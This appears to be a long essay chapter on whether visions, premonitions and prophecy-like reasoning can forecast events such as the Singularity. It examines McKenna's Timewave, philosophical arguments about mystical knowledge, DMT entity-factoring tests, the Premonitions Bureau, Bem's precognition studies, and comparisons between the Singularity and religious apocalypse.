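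Watkins began as an admirer. While working on his doctorate, he offered McKenna mathematical help, and McKenna replied that he hoped the Timewave would predict large new prime numbers. This would have been an excellent test, since anyone with a computer can check whether a number is prime. But Watkins could see that a graph made in this way had no chance of passing it.

The two men met in Palenque, Mexico, in the spring of 1996 and had three long discussions. Watkins had found a footnote in an appendix to the software manual, printed on the wrong page. In it Meyer explained that half of the 384 data points had been put in reverse order. He called this the "mysterious 'half twist'" and wrote that the reason for it was "not well understood at present".

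McKenna said he couldn't remember why he had done it. Meyer had noticed the reversal only in 1994, when he reconstructed the calculation, and thought one of the programmers who helped McKenna in the 1970s might have been responsible. Watkins thought McKenna had most likely been adjusting the numbers to match history better. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, the match is not evidence for the theory, because McKenna built it in.

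McKenna accepted that if he couldn't justify the step, he couldn't expect anyone to take the theory seriously. He said he was willing to admit this publicly. He first put up a web page that Watkins found misleading, then published Watkins's own account under the title "Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination".

McKenna then changed his mind. A physicist, John Sheliak, produced a complicated revision of the mathematics, and McKenna presented the removal of the half twist as an improvement. New software followed, and by 2010 people were comparing four versions of the wave. McKenna's change of mind damages the theory more than the half twist does. He had thought the original curve fitted history well, and now claimed that a substantially different one with the same end date fitted even better. If both curves could pass his test of fit, the test was far too easy.

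McKenna answered the objection by pointing out that the Timewave showed a very large surge of novelty in the spring of 1996. Perhaps, then, it had predicted its own downfall, but by that reasoning no discovery could have counted against it.

When Watkins challenged him about the retraction, McKenna argued that the theory was worth spreading even if it had no basis in truth, because if enough people expected a global transformation in 2012, they would act in ways that made one more likely. Watkins found this irresponsible at the time, but conceded in 2010 that McKenna might have had a point, since a documentary was by then using the date to urge people to work for change. But if McKenna would promote the date whether or not he believed in it, the fact that he promoted it is not evidence that the date was right.

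### What happened on 21 December 2012

McKenna died in April 2000, more than twelve years before the date he had predicted. In his last year he described the coming event to Horgan as "some enormously reality-rearranging thing". He said it could be a truly intelligent computer, a time machine, an alien spaceship or an asteroid. Nothing of the kind happened on that date, so the forecast failed even though many different events would have fulfilled it.

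McKenna's score depends on which of his statements one uses. On stage in New York in May 1999, he told his audience that something on 21 December 2012 would bring "the end of life as we know it". Taken as a certainty, that prediction earns a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Over lunch the next day, Horgan asked whether he really thought the apocalypse would arrive then. He hesitated and said, "No." He also called the theory "a trillion to one shot", which would earn an almost perfect score. Writing eleven months before the date, Sirius (2012) likewise says in *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012* that McKenna took the role of prophet less seriously than some of his followers did. But followers who had bought his books and tapes mostly got the version he gave on stage.

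McKenna had predicted infinite novelty on a particular day in December 2012, but AI systems have changed much more since then than they did that year. The neural network that won the image-recognition contest that autumn made 2012 an important year for AI, but it is little evidence for his prediction, because people can usually find an important scientific result within a few months of any date they choose.

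He was more accurate about the technology. In the same talk he predicted that artificial intelligence would soon produce machines smarter than any human, and warned that people would be in serious trouble if those machines lacked compassion. Horgan told him that AI was a joke and a failure. The prediction was too optimistic about timing, but Horgan's dismissal has proved more mistaken.

McKenna could have reached that part of his forecast without psilocybin. He followed science closely and told Horgan that *Scientific American* was a major inspiration. Sirius traces McKenna's picture of a world where whatever people imagine "simply comes to be" to virtual reality, desktop manufacturing and Eric Drexler's predictions about building things molecule by molecule. The psilocybin experience led McKenna to look for a map of time in the *I Ching* and gave him enough confidence in the result to defend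 it for some 25 years, but he chose the date himself.

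## Whether visions carry information: arguments and experiments

Lilly and McKenna were poor forecasters, but their records don't show that visions can never carry information, just as Kurzweil's wrong predictions for 2019 don't show that nobody can extrapolate a trend. Some philosophers have argued that people who have such experiences may be right to believe them. Psychologists have since tested how far people can trust a feeling of insight, and a few researchers have designed tests for the beings that drug users report meeting.

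### William James and the feeling of being shown a truth

The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the classic account of mystical states in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). Eaton's *Mysticism & Empiricism* lists four features that James found in them. The states are hard to put into words, they pass quickly, and they seem to happen to people without their causing them. They also give people a sense of having been shown a truth, which James called their noetic quality.

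James thought that people who have mystical states usually treat them as authoritative and have a right to do so, because their beliefs rest on direct experience, as belief in tables and chairs does. Nobody else has a duty to accept their reports. But James also thought mystical states show that ordinary waking consciousness is only one kind among several, so outsiders shouldn't dismiss the reports out of hand and can treat them as hypotheses.

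This verdict works best for claims that nobody can check, such as the claim that the universe is fundamentally good. It works badly for predicted dates, because anyone can check them once they have passed. Someone whose vision convinced them that history would end on 21 December 2012 had the same evidence against it the next day as everyone else.

James knew the feeling could mislead. After trying nitrous oxide, he wrote that it seems to reveal "depth beyond depth of truth", but that any words left over afterwards turn out to be nonsense. Under ether, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes believed he had grasped the one great truth behind all human experience. He wrote it down, and when he recovered he found that his note read, "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout."

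Researchers now measure the noetic quality with a questionnaire. Its first version came from Walter Pahnke, who on Good Friday 1962 gave psilocybin to ten theology students and an active placebo to ten others. Participants rated items, such as having known the universe in its wholeness, on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings measure how strongly people felt they had learned something, but can't show whether they had learned anything.

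The psychologist Katherine MacLean later analyzed answers from a large group of psilocybin users and found that the items on noetic quality rose and fell together with those on unity and sacredness. The sense of truth therefore seems to be part of a general state, whatever the person is thinking about. What they think about may depend on who and where they are. For example, one of Pahnke's students heard the scripture read by a "chorus of angels in bass clef", while Lilly, who thought of brains as computers, received a message about computers.

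### Alston's comparison with sight

The philosopher William Alston made a more ambitious case in *Perceiving God* (1991). He began with ordinary perception. Nobody can prove that the senses are reliable without using them. Someone who checks her eyes by touching the table is relying on touch, and someone who cites the successes of science is relying on what scientists observed. Alston argued that people are still reasonable to trust their senses, because the practice is well established, it has ways of catching mistakes, and nobody has shown it to be unreliable.

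Alston argued that Christian mystical practice meets the same standard. It is centuries old and has its own checks for mistakes. Believers compare a supposed perception of God with scripture, the judgment of experienced people and its effects on the person's life. He concluded that someone who seems to perceive God is justified in believing that she does, unless she has a reason to doubt it.

The most obvious difficulty is that mystics in different religions perceive incompatible things. Alston admitted that this weakens the justification for their beliefs but denied that it removes it. Critics also point out that people can check what others see and use it to make successful predictions, which they can't do with mystical perception. Alston replied that it is unfair to demand the checks of one practice from another, because God may not behave in the regular, learnable ways that physical objects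 do.

That is a fair answer about God, but it doesn't support a vision of machines taking over the mines and factories. People can see mines and factories, so the ordinary checks apply to claims about them. Lilly and McKenna also lacked the kind of tradition Alston's argument depends on, since no community had spent centuries learning to tell good ketamine messages from bad ones. McKenna backed out of his retraction after Watkins checked his mathematics.

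### What only experience can teach

A more promising defense of visions starts from the limits of description. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Someone who has never eaten a durian can't learn its taste by reading about it. Paul also asks you to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say that it is wonderful, but that you can't understand it as a human. Becoming a vampire would also change what you care about, so you can't use your present preferences to judge whether you would like it.

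Life after the Singularity, as Vinge imagined it, would be transformative in both ways. Arguments and growth models give people less insight into what it would be like than into the other three things to foresee. A person whose sense of being a separate self has dissolved on a drug may be better able than others to imagine minds merging.

But Paul's argument also shows why the visionary couldn't know this. Someone who eats a strange fruit in a dream learns how the dream fruit tastes, but she would have to eat a durian to learn that it tastes the same. Similarly, a vision might happen to match what merged minds will feel, but nobody could confirm the match until there were merged minds to ask. Even a perfect match would give no information about when merged minds will exist.

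### Making false claims feel true

If noetic quality were a reliable sign of truth, a strong feeling of insight would be some evidence for what a vision contains. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues tested whether people can attach such a feeling to the wrong idea. They showed 300 people factual claims, some true and some false, each with one word scrambled. A participant might read that "ithlium" is the lightest of all metals, work out that the word is lithium, and then rate how true the claim seemed.

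Participants rated claims as truer after solving an anagram of a missing word in them, even when the claims were false. Solving the anagram reveals the word but is no evidence for the claim. The effect was largest when the solution came with an "aha" feeling, at about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

In 2022 the team repeated the experiment with claims about how the world works, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. Among 3,000 participants, these claims also seemed truer when an anagram produced an aha. A further experiment with 1,564 people found that the effect occurred only when the aha came while the person was looking at the claim.

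Feelings of insight are still useful in ordinary life. People who solve a puzzle in a sudden flash are right more often than people who work it out step by step, probably because the flash draws on things they already know. But the feeling can mislead when something other than knowledge produces it. An anagram can do this for a moment, and a drug might do it for hours, making whatever idea is present feel convincing.

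There is less direct evidence on drugs. In a 2021 placebo-controlled trial with 60 volunteers, Natasha Mason and colleagues found that people on psilocybin rated their ideas as more insightful but did worse on tests of creative thinking. Manoj Doss, Laukkonen and others proposed in 2024 that psychedelics increase the number and intensity of insights, including false ones. This is still a theory, and nobody has measured what share of psychedelic insights are false.

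These drugs can also produce a feeling of familiarity without the knowledge it normally indicates. *Psychedelics trigger a bizarre memory paradox* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which users described a strong sense of returning to a place or state they had known before, though their surroundings seemed strange and new. Someone who feels this about a vision of the future could easily mistake it for recognition.

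The insights may still help the people who have them. Eaton cites a review of 12 clinical trials, 10 of which found that patients with stronger mystical experiences improved more. One smoker came out of a session convinced that she had died as a smoker and returned as a non-smoker. That belief may have helped her quit, but a belief can help for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### Asking the beings to factor a number

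Some visions include beings that a person could question. The psychedelic DMT, when smoked or injected, produces a brief and very intense trip, often with beings that seem intelligent. *Survey of entity encounter experiences occasioned by inhaled N,N-dimethyltryptamine* (Davis, Clifton and colleagues, 2020) covered more than 2,500 people who said they had met one. Of these, 19% said they had received a prediction about the future, though an online survey can't show whether the predictions came true. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fundamental Perception of Reality Altered After Using Psychedelic DMT*, 80% said the experience had changed their basic idea of reality, and more than half of those who had been atheists no longer called themselves atheists.

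In *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, the computer scientist Marko Rodriguez (2006) proposed asking the beings a question with a checkable answer. A volunteer would memorize a large number, take DMT and ask one of the beings for a prime factor of it. Factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can check an answer by dividing. Unlike McKenna's account of novelty, the test therefore needs no judge to interpret it.

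Rodriguez also described two harder versions. To test whether the beings continue to exist between trips, the volunteer asks them to keep the answer until the next trip. To test whether different people visit the same place, one volunteer delivers the number and another, who has never seen it, tries to bring back a factor. He thought a single success would be enough.

His numbers are too small for that. His main example is 23,467, which is 31 × 757. Singing to the Plants' *Testing the Spirits*, a blog post about the proposal, uses 12,233, which is 13 × 941. Every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 12,233 is about 110.6, and there are only 29 primes below that. Someone who picks one of them at random has a 1 in 29 chance of being right, and if ten people try, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will succeed. A volunteer could also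 calculate the answer by dividing by the primes in order, reaching 13 on the sixth division.

A larger number fixes this. A computer could multiply two random 15-digit primes. There are about 27 trillion such primes, so a guess would succeed less than once in ten trillion tries. The volunteer would have to memorize about 30 digits and bring back 15, slightly fewer than a bank card number has. Even then, a right answer might come from the volunteer's own brain. Qualia Computing's *Break Out of the Simulation Day* (2019) warns that an unusual state of consciousness could be good at certain calculations. The post suggests that a being would have to factor a number of roughly 3,000 digits in ten seconds before people could rule this out.

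Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, worked out what the experiment would take in *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*. He wanted a number of about 800 digits, far beyond what computers could factor. Well-known challenge numbers would not do, because if someone returned with the right factors, the likeliest explanation would be that they had stolen or computed the answer. He estimated the cost as follows, in 2015 dollars:

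1. Learning to memorize such a number takes about 30 hours, worth $240 at the minimum wage.
2. A gram of DMT costs $130 and is enough for about 19 trips.
3. If 20% of trips include beings, as in an earlier study with injected DMT, the volunteer meets them three or four times.
4. In experiments on lucid dreaming, people managed to carry out a planned action on a quarter to a third of attempts, so the volunteer will remember to ask the question about once.

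One question would therefore cost $370, and further ones much less. The hardest part would be remembering an answer hundreds of digits long, so as a fallback he considered using a 400-digit number with a factor of about 200 digits.

The right length for the number depends on whom the result should convince. A correct 15-digit factor would rightly astonish an honest volunteer who knew she had no phone in the room, but outsiders would suspect a hidden one. They would also find success with an 800-digit number hard to explain away. James thought that mystical experiences have authority only for the people who have them, but a well-chosen number would extend that authority to others.

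### Why failure proves little

Singing to the Plants gives a second-hand report of one attempt. James Kent, a magazine editor who has long doubted that the beings are real, asked one for a prime factor of 23,788. It responded with an image of an undulating Twinkie on a rotating lotus. The number was a poor choice for a test because it is even, so "two" would have been a correct answer.

In Scott Alexander's short story *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person*, published on Slate Star Codex, the narrator meets a cactus person and a big green bat in a vision. He begs them to factor a 100-digit number, explaining that this would persuade people to take their message seriously. They answer "Universal love" and "Transcendent joy", and the bat tells him that he is asking the wrong kind of question. After he wakes up, the cactus person and the bat compare answers and find that both factored the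 number correctly.

If the beings give no answer, they may not exist, but as the joke suggests, they may also be unable to do mathematics, unwilling to help or impossible to understand. Beings that sometimes answer could also miss every question by chance. Branwen calculated that ten unanswered questions would be compatible with beings that answer up to 28% of the time. Repeated failure can therefore rule out beings that reliably answer such questions, but not every kind of being.

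That nearly settles whether anyone can learn about the Singularity from such beings, because one that can't or won't pass on fifteen digits is a poor source for when it will happen.

### The 2026 proposal

A newer set of tests comes from *Traces of the Other*, a 2026 preprint by the neurobiologist Andrew Gallimore, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and their colleague Niffe Hermansson. Neuroscience News reprints its abstract in *The Mathematical Architecture of Altered Consciousness*. Hoffman's theory, conscious realism, holds that reality consists of interacting conscious agents and that the physical world is a simplified display, something like a computer desktop, that helps people survive. The preprint suggests that DMT disrupts this display and lets normally imperceptible agents influence what people experience. It presents this as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that the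 beings are real.

In Nautilus' *Turning the Psychedelic Experience into a Math Problem* (2026), Gallimore doubts that the detailed alien worlds people see on DMT are hallucinations, because the brain evolved to model the ordinary world. He compares the brain building these worlds to a five-year-old suddenly speaking an unfamiliar language fluently. A native speaker could tell whether the child was fluent or just babbling, but nobody can check an alien world that way. The neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris, who worked on a trial of long DMT infusions, thinks meeting a being on the drug is a more elaborate version of seeing faces in clouds.

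The infusions make longer experiments possible. The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* reports that the infusions can keep a person in the DMT state for up to an hour. It also describes two of the proposed tests. In one, a computer in a sealed room shows blue or yellow at random, and the volunteer tries to learn the color from a being. In the other, two isolated volunteers try to pass a random word through a being they both meet.

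The color test is easier than factoring for a badly disoriented volunteer, but it needs many trials because a guess is right half the time. Someone who only guesses will get 15 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time, so in a group of 50 volunteers, at least one would probably do that well by luck. Researchers would therefore have to fix the number of trials in advance and count every volunteer, including those who report that the beings refused to cooperate.

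Even a convincing success would show only that information had reached the volunteer somehow. Other laboratories would need to rule out ordinary leaks, such as a technician who knew the color, before anyone accepted conscious realism. The researchers concede that they can't guarantee cooperation, so a failure would be ambiguous in the way Alexander's story suggests. *Traces of the Other*, a page from Hoffman's Trace Institute, claims that its predictions can "falsify" the hypothesis, but this is too strong unless the researchers say beforehand how much cooperation they expect.

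Gallimore has also suggested sending experts into the DMT state to look for feats beyond human ability. The podcast Health Longevity Secrets mentions geometric transformations that a mathematician might watch a being perform. This is a worse test than the colored screen because the mathematician would be on DMT too, and Laukkonen's experiments give reason to distrust feelings like her sense of having seen something impossible. She would need to bring back a proof that sober colleagues could check.

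### The Premonitions Bureau

A being that knew the color of a hidden screen could still know nothing about the future. People have tested foreknowledge separately, mostly without drugs.

In October 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. John Barker, a psychiatrist, heard that some people had sensed the disaster coming. He appealed for accounts through Peter Fairley, the science correspondent of London's *Evening Standard*, and received 76 replies. But most people described their premonitions only after they knew what had happened, when memory could have reshaped a vague bad dream into a dream about Aberfan.

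Barker and Fairley therefore opened the Premonitions Bureau at the newspaper in January 1967. People sent in premonitions, and the staff recorded when each one arrived and watched the news for matches. They scored each premonition out of 11, with up to five points for how unusual it was, up to five for accuracy and one for timing. According to the journalist Sam Knight, the bureau received 723 premonitions in its first fifteen months and counted 18 of them, or 2.5%, as hits. Two people, a telephone operator named Alan Hencher and a teacher named Lorna Middleton, supplied 12 of the 18.

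Hencher made the most impressive prediction. In March 1967 he warned Barker of a plane crash in mountains that would kill 123 or 124 people. About a month later an airliner crashed in Cyprus, killing 126. The number is close, but Hencher gave no date, and fatal crashes were common in the 1960s. His prediction was also the best match among hundreds of submissions, and the best of that many vague guesses will usually look good.

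The bureau improved on collecting stories afterwards, because nobody could rewrite a premonition once it was on file. But it lacked a baseline, as did the futurists' scores. Barker could have asked judges to compare the premonitions with news from another year as well, without telling them which year was correct. If they had found about 18 matches there too, the hits would have been no evidence of foresight. His scoring was also badly suited to forecasting, since a premonition with the wrong date could still earn 10 of 11 points.

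### Bem's experiments and the replications

Laboratory experiments can supply the missing baseline. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine of them, with more than 1,000 participants, in a leading journal. In one, students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which hid a picture. The computer chose the position at random only after they had guessed, so they should have been right 50% of the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time. In another, students took a memory test and recalled more of the words that they practiced afterward. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

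The curtain result came from about 1,560 guesses at erotic pictures. With that many guesses, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points, so a score of 53.1% is unusual but far from impossible. Researchers who can choose which pictures, participants or comparisons to report can also find such results without cheating, much as McKenna could find a fit by sliding his curve along the timeline.

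Other psychologists soon tried to repeat the memory experiments. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French each ran one and found no effect. Jeff Galak and colleagues ran seven with 3,289 participants, and the average effect was close to zero. Bem and his supporters answered with an analysis of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, which found a small positive effect overall. But combining many studies can't remove a bias that they share, such as the tendency to publish successes more often than failures.

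Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues tried to settle the matter for the curtain experiment with the Transparent Psi Project. Before collecting data, they asked both believers and skeptics to agree on the design, and they registered the analysis. They sent each guess straight to a public archive and had outside auditors watch for mistakes. The results, published in 2023, covered more than 37,000 guesses, of which 49.89% were correct. With that many guesses, chance typically moves the score by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect as large as Bem's would have been obvious.

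The result rules out an effect of that size among ordinary participants guessing about pictures, but not a smaller one, such as a true rate of 50.2%, or an ability that only a few people have. Wittmann (2026), in *Beyond self, time, and space*, argues that spontaneous premonitions often come at emotionally important moments, which are hard to recreate in a laboratory. He accepts that the experimental effects are small and that replications have been inconsistent. Barker's bureau avoided the need for a laboratory by collecting premonitions as they happened, and a website could now do the same on a far larger scale, with a proper comparison period.

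Even if Bem had been right, his effect would have been little help in forecasting the Singularity. Suppose someone who is right 53% of the time on yes-or-no questions has a premonition that it will come within twenty years. The likelihood ratio is 53/47, or about 1.13. A person who had put the chance of its coming by then at 20% should now put it at 22%.

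## Whether resemblance to religious prophecy counts against the Singularity

Religious prophets have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and every date so far has passed without it. Many critics think the Singularity is the same prophecy in technical language. Like early Christians, its believers expect the world as people know it to end soon, a power far greater than humanity to take over, and people to escape death. The critics conclude that hope and fear explain the belief and evidence has little to do with it. The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS quotes, calls the movement "a kind of secular religion".

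The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) treats it as a mistake to ask whether Ray Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity is accurate, because prophecies mainly express the anxieties and hopes of their age. But whether machines will soon do research better than people is a factual question.

### The apocalyptic pattern

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. He finds the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The table adds Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which fits the pattern much less well.

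| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good (1965) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit learning, then die | Humanity may not survive without ultraintelligent machines |
| What brings the change | God | The evolution of technology | Machines that design better machines |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of machine minds | Not described |
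| What people become | Immortals in glorified bodies | Immortal minds copied into machines | Not described |
| How sure it is | Preordained | Inevitable | First machine more likely than not by 2000 |

Moravec and Kurzweil even expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, writes that such promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding. So critics who cite him as having refuted the Singularity claim more than he does.

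He uses Japan to show that religion affects what people expect from machines. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In these accounts, robots join the existing world rather than offer an escape from it. Moravec's Japanese colleagues could see the same trends in computing that he did, so the trends alone probably don't explain his hope for mind uploading.

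Religion does less to explain when people expect powerful AI. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. If Christian ideas about the apocalypse were the main reason people expected such machines soon, the researchers who had studied in North America should have given the earlier date.

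### Enthusiasts who noticed the resemblance

Several people who took the Singularity seriously had already made the comparison. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the physicist and novelist David Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill. His other examples included Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, space colonies, and nuclear power that would be too cheap to meter. Nuclear reactors worked, but they never made energy nearly free. AI could likewise succeed as a technology and still disappoint the people who expect it to save them.

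Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity would destroy itself unless it soon became much wiser. This is a reason to want a singularity but not to expect one, so the critics are right on this point.

In the same discussion, the writer Damien Broderick quoted Anders Sandberg, who considered what he called the Transcension the most dangerous version of the idea because it is so overwhelming. In this version, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards ends the conversation, just as saying "It is the Will of God" does. People may also start to see the event as destiny and feel helpless. Much of the Singularity's resemblance to a religion therefore comes from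 the claim that it is unpredictable, and the arguments for the strong form of that claim are poor.

Another commenter, the philosopher Max More, found "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in Vinge's scenario. He took the scenario's emotional appeal as a reason to examine its assumptions, and he doubted that a transformation would be sudden, partly because a very fast mind would need slower ones to cooperate. This seems the right way to use the comparison, because it leads to objections that people can assess without knowing anything about religion.

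### Teilhard's Omega Point

The religious forecast of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, resembles the Singularity more closely than the Book of Revelation does. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 shortly after his death, he argued that evolution tends to produce more complex and more conscious beings. He said humans had added a layer of thought to the planet, which he called the noosphere. As they multiplied on a round Earth with limited room, their minds would be forced closer together, until thought converged on a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. This forecast is closest to the second of Vinge's four routes, in which large networks and their users become superhuman together, and it doesn't need superintelligent machines.

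Part of the forecast can be checked. Teilhard expected people to become more closely connected, and about three-quarters of them now use the internet, though anyone who had watched the telegraph and telephone spread could have predicted something similar. He also expected thought to converge, but Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that people's values had diverged worldwide, most of all on tolerance and self-expression.

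A defender could reply that forty years is a very short time in evolution. Teilhard gave no date for the Omega Point, and he allowed that evil might either fade away before the end or grow alongside good until humanity split. No observation in the next century could count against such a forecast, so his followers can't test the part that matters most to them. Brin objected instead to the usual version of the idea, in which a single being absorbs everyone, though Teilhard himself thought that individuals would become more fully themselves.

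### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle its truth

Even if Kurzweil believes in the Singularity because he longs to escape death, as critics claim, he could still be right. Someone may see a doctor only because they are terrified of cancer and still turn out to have a tumor. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from its origin. The same inference would also work against the critics, because people can reject the Singularity out of fear or a dislike of anything that sounds religious.

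Why someone holds a belief affects how much weight other people should give to their holding it. If hope would have produced just as many believers whether or not the Singularity was coming, then their number and sincerity aren't evidence either way. But this doesn't weaken Good's reasoning or METR's measurements. It is also unclear how far hope influences the forecasts, since Armstrong and Sotala found little sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them.

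### End-time predictions as a reference class

The record of past predictions supports a better argument. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, notes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, and asks why anyone should believe the latest ones. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) describes a recent example. Joshua Mhlakela, a South African, said that Jesus had told him in a 2018 dream that he would come to take his church on September 23 and 24, 2025. The prediction spread widely on TikTok, and the dates passed without incident.

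Prophecies that everyone will die would have a perfect record of failure however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to count one that came true. But Mhlakela expected many people to be left behind, and predictions of that kind have failed just as consistently.

How much the Singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy should lower anyone's estimate of its probability depends on how likely it is to belong in the same class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5% of end-time prophecies come true on time, compared with 15% of predictions about major new technologies. Someone who thinks the Singularity is equally likely to belong to either class should start at about 8%. Someone who is 90% sure that it belongs with the prophecies should start at about 2%, which is still four times the figure for prophecies alone.

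To choose the weights, it helps to look at how people arrived at their predictions as well as what they predicted. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758. People had long seen comets as omens of disaster, so his prediction could have passed for a prophecy if judged only by its subject. But Halley had compared the paths of earlier comets using Isaac Newton's physics, and a German amateur saw the comet on Christmas night 1758. Newton also studied the Book of Daniel and calculated that the world would not end before 2060. That calculation neither discredits his physics nor gains credibility from it.

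In Geraci's account, Kurzweil and Moravec distinguish their forecasts from religious prophecy by saying that they extrapolate from measured progress in computing. Geraci grants that this is more promising than relying on a dream, but objects that extrapolation can't predict surprises or economic limits. Defenders of the Singularity as a technical hypothesis can also point out that people can dispute each premise of Good's argument separately, and that its conclusion doesn't include eternal life. Many people who now expect superintelligence fear that it will kill everyone, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking. But fear can also distort judgment, and apocalyptic religion has long relied on it.

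These replies are stronger for some parts of the Singularity than for others. Geraci wrote in 2018 that Moravec's vision seemed little closer than it had in the 1980s, when Kurzweil's team at Google was working on suggested replies to emails. This is still fair for uploading, since nobody can copy even a mouse's mind into a computer, but it is out of date for machine intelligence, now that AI systems write most of Anthropic's new code. The promises that most resemble religion, such as immortality and the resurrection of the dead, have the least evidence. The resemblance is therefore a rough guide to which of Kurzweil's claims need the most scrutiny, but not a reason to reject them all.

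### How to find Anthropic in the Book of Revelation

Prophecies often seem to come true because readers can fit a vague text to almost anything. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, made fun of this in a talk called "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation", which he later posted as Astral Codex Ten's *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025). Revelation describes a beast with seven heads and ten horns. Alexander concludes that the beast is Anthropic, because the company has seven co-founders and investors call a company worth more than $10 billion a "decacorn", which he translates as "ten-horned".

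He then finds blasphemy in all seven co-founders' names. He reads "Tom Brown", for instance, as "dark twin", because Thomas means "twin" and brown is a dark color. He calculates that if 1% of people have blasphemous names, the chance that all seven would is 0.01⁷, or one in a hundred trillion.

The multiplication is correct, but the 1% is far too low, because someone this inventive could find blasphemy in nearly any name. If he could do it for 90% of them, the chance of succeeding with all seven would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. He also looked for a company with seven chief executives or presidents before he tried co-founders, and the calculation leaves out those failed attempts. McKenna had the same freedom when he slid his curve along history until it ended in 2012.

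Alexander identifies the investor Marc Andreessen as the Antichrist, who gives the beast its power. An audience member pointed out that Andreessen had no stake in Anthropic. Alexander answered that the verse might refer to Andreessen's lobbying against AI regulation, or that Andreessen might invest in the company later, so the missing investment couldn't count against the theory.

The lecture also describes "chronocentrism", a bias that leads people to think their own era uniquely important. In the tenth century a bishop declared Pope John XV to be the Antichrist, and in the nineteenth some Russian Old Believers said it was Napoleon. People can make the same mistake with graphs. Alexander Chislenko, another commenter on Vinge's idea in 1998, observed that people had been excited by charts of population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer speed. Each time, all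 of history looked like a preparation for whatever was growing fastest. Kurzweil's chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer has a related weakness, because people list recent events in more detail than distant ones. Someone in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart with the milestones crowding toward 1900.

### What believers do when the date passes

People who compare the Singularity to a cult often expect its believers to explain away any missed date. The classic evidence is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. When neither came, she reported a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had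 been cancelled. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts, which believers could relieve by persuading others to agree.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, gives a very different account, based partly on Festinger's newly unsealed papers. He shows that the group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. The researchers also interfered. Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then came back and announced that his doubts were gone, after which Martin wrote the message about the light. A paid observer had also invented a dream about a flood, which Martin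 took as independent confirmation.

Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her group broke up, and later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction. But Kelly found no record that her main supporters, Charles and Lillian Laughead, ever recanted. In May 1955 they were waiting for another saucer, which a different medium had promised. The historian Aaron Gulyas objects in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure.

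The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one case. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones reply that many other studies support the theory. They add that Festinger and his colleagues gave five conditions for beliefs to intensify and never claimed that this always happens.

Whether groups usually survive a failed prophecy is a separate question. Dawson (1999) concluded that many do. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that most collapse, and that scholars have overlooked this because surviving groups are easier to find. He also finds that groups do better when their prophecy came from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than when it came from a leader's personal revelation.

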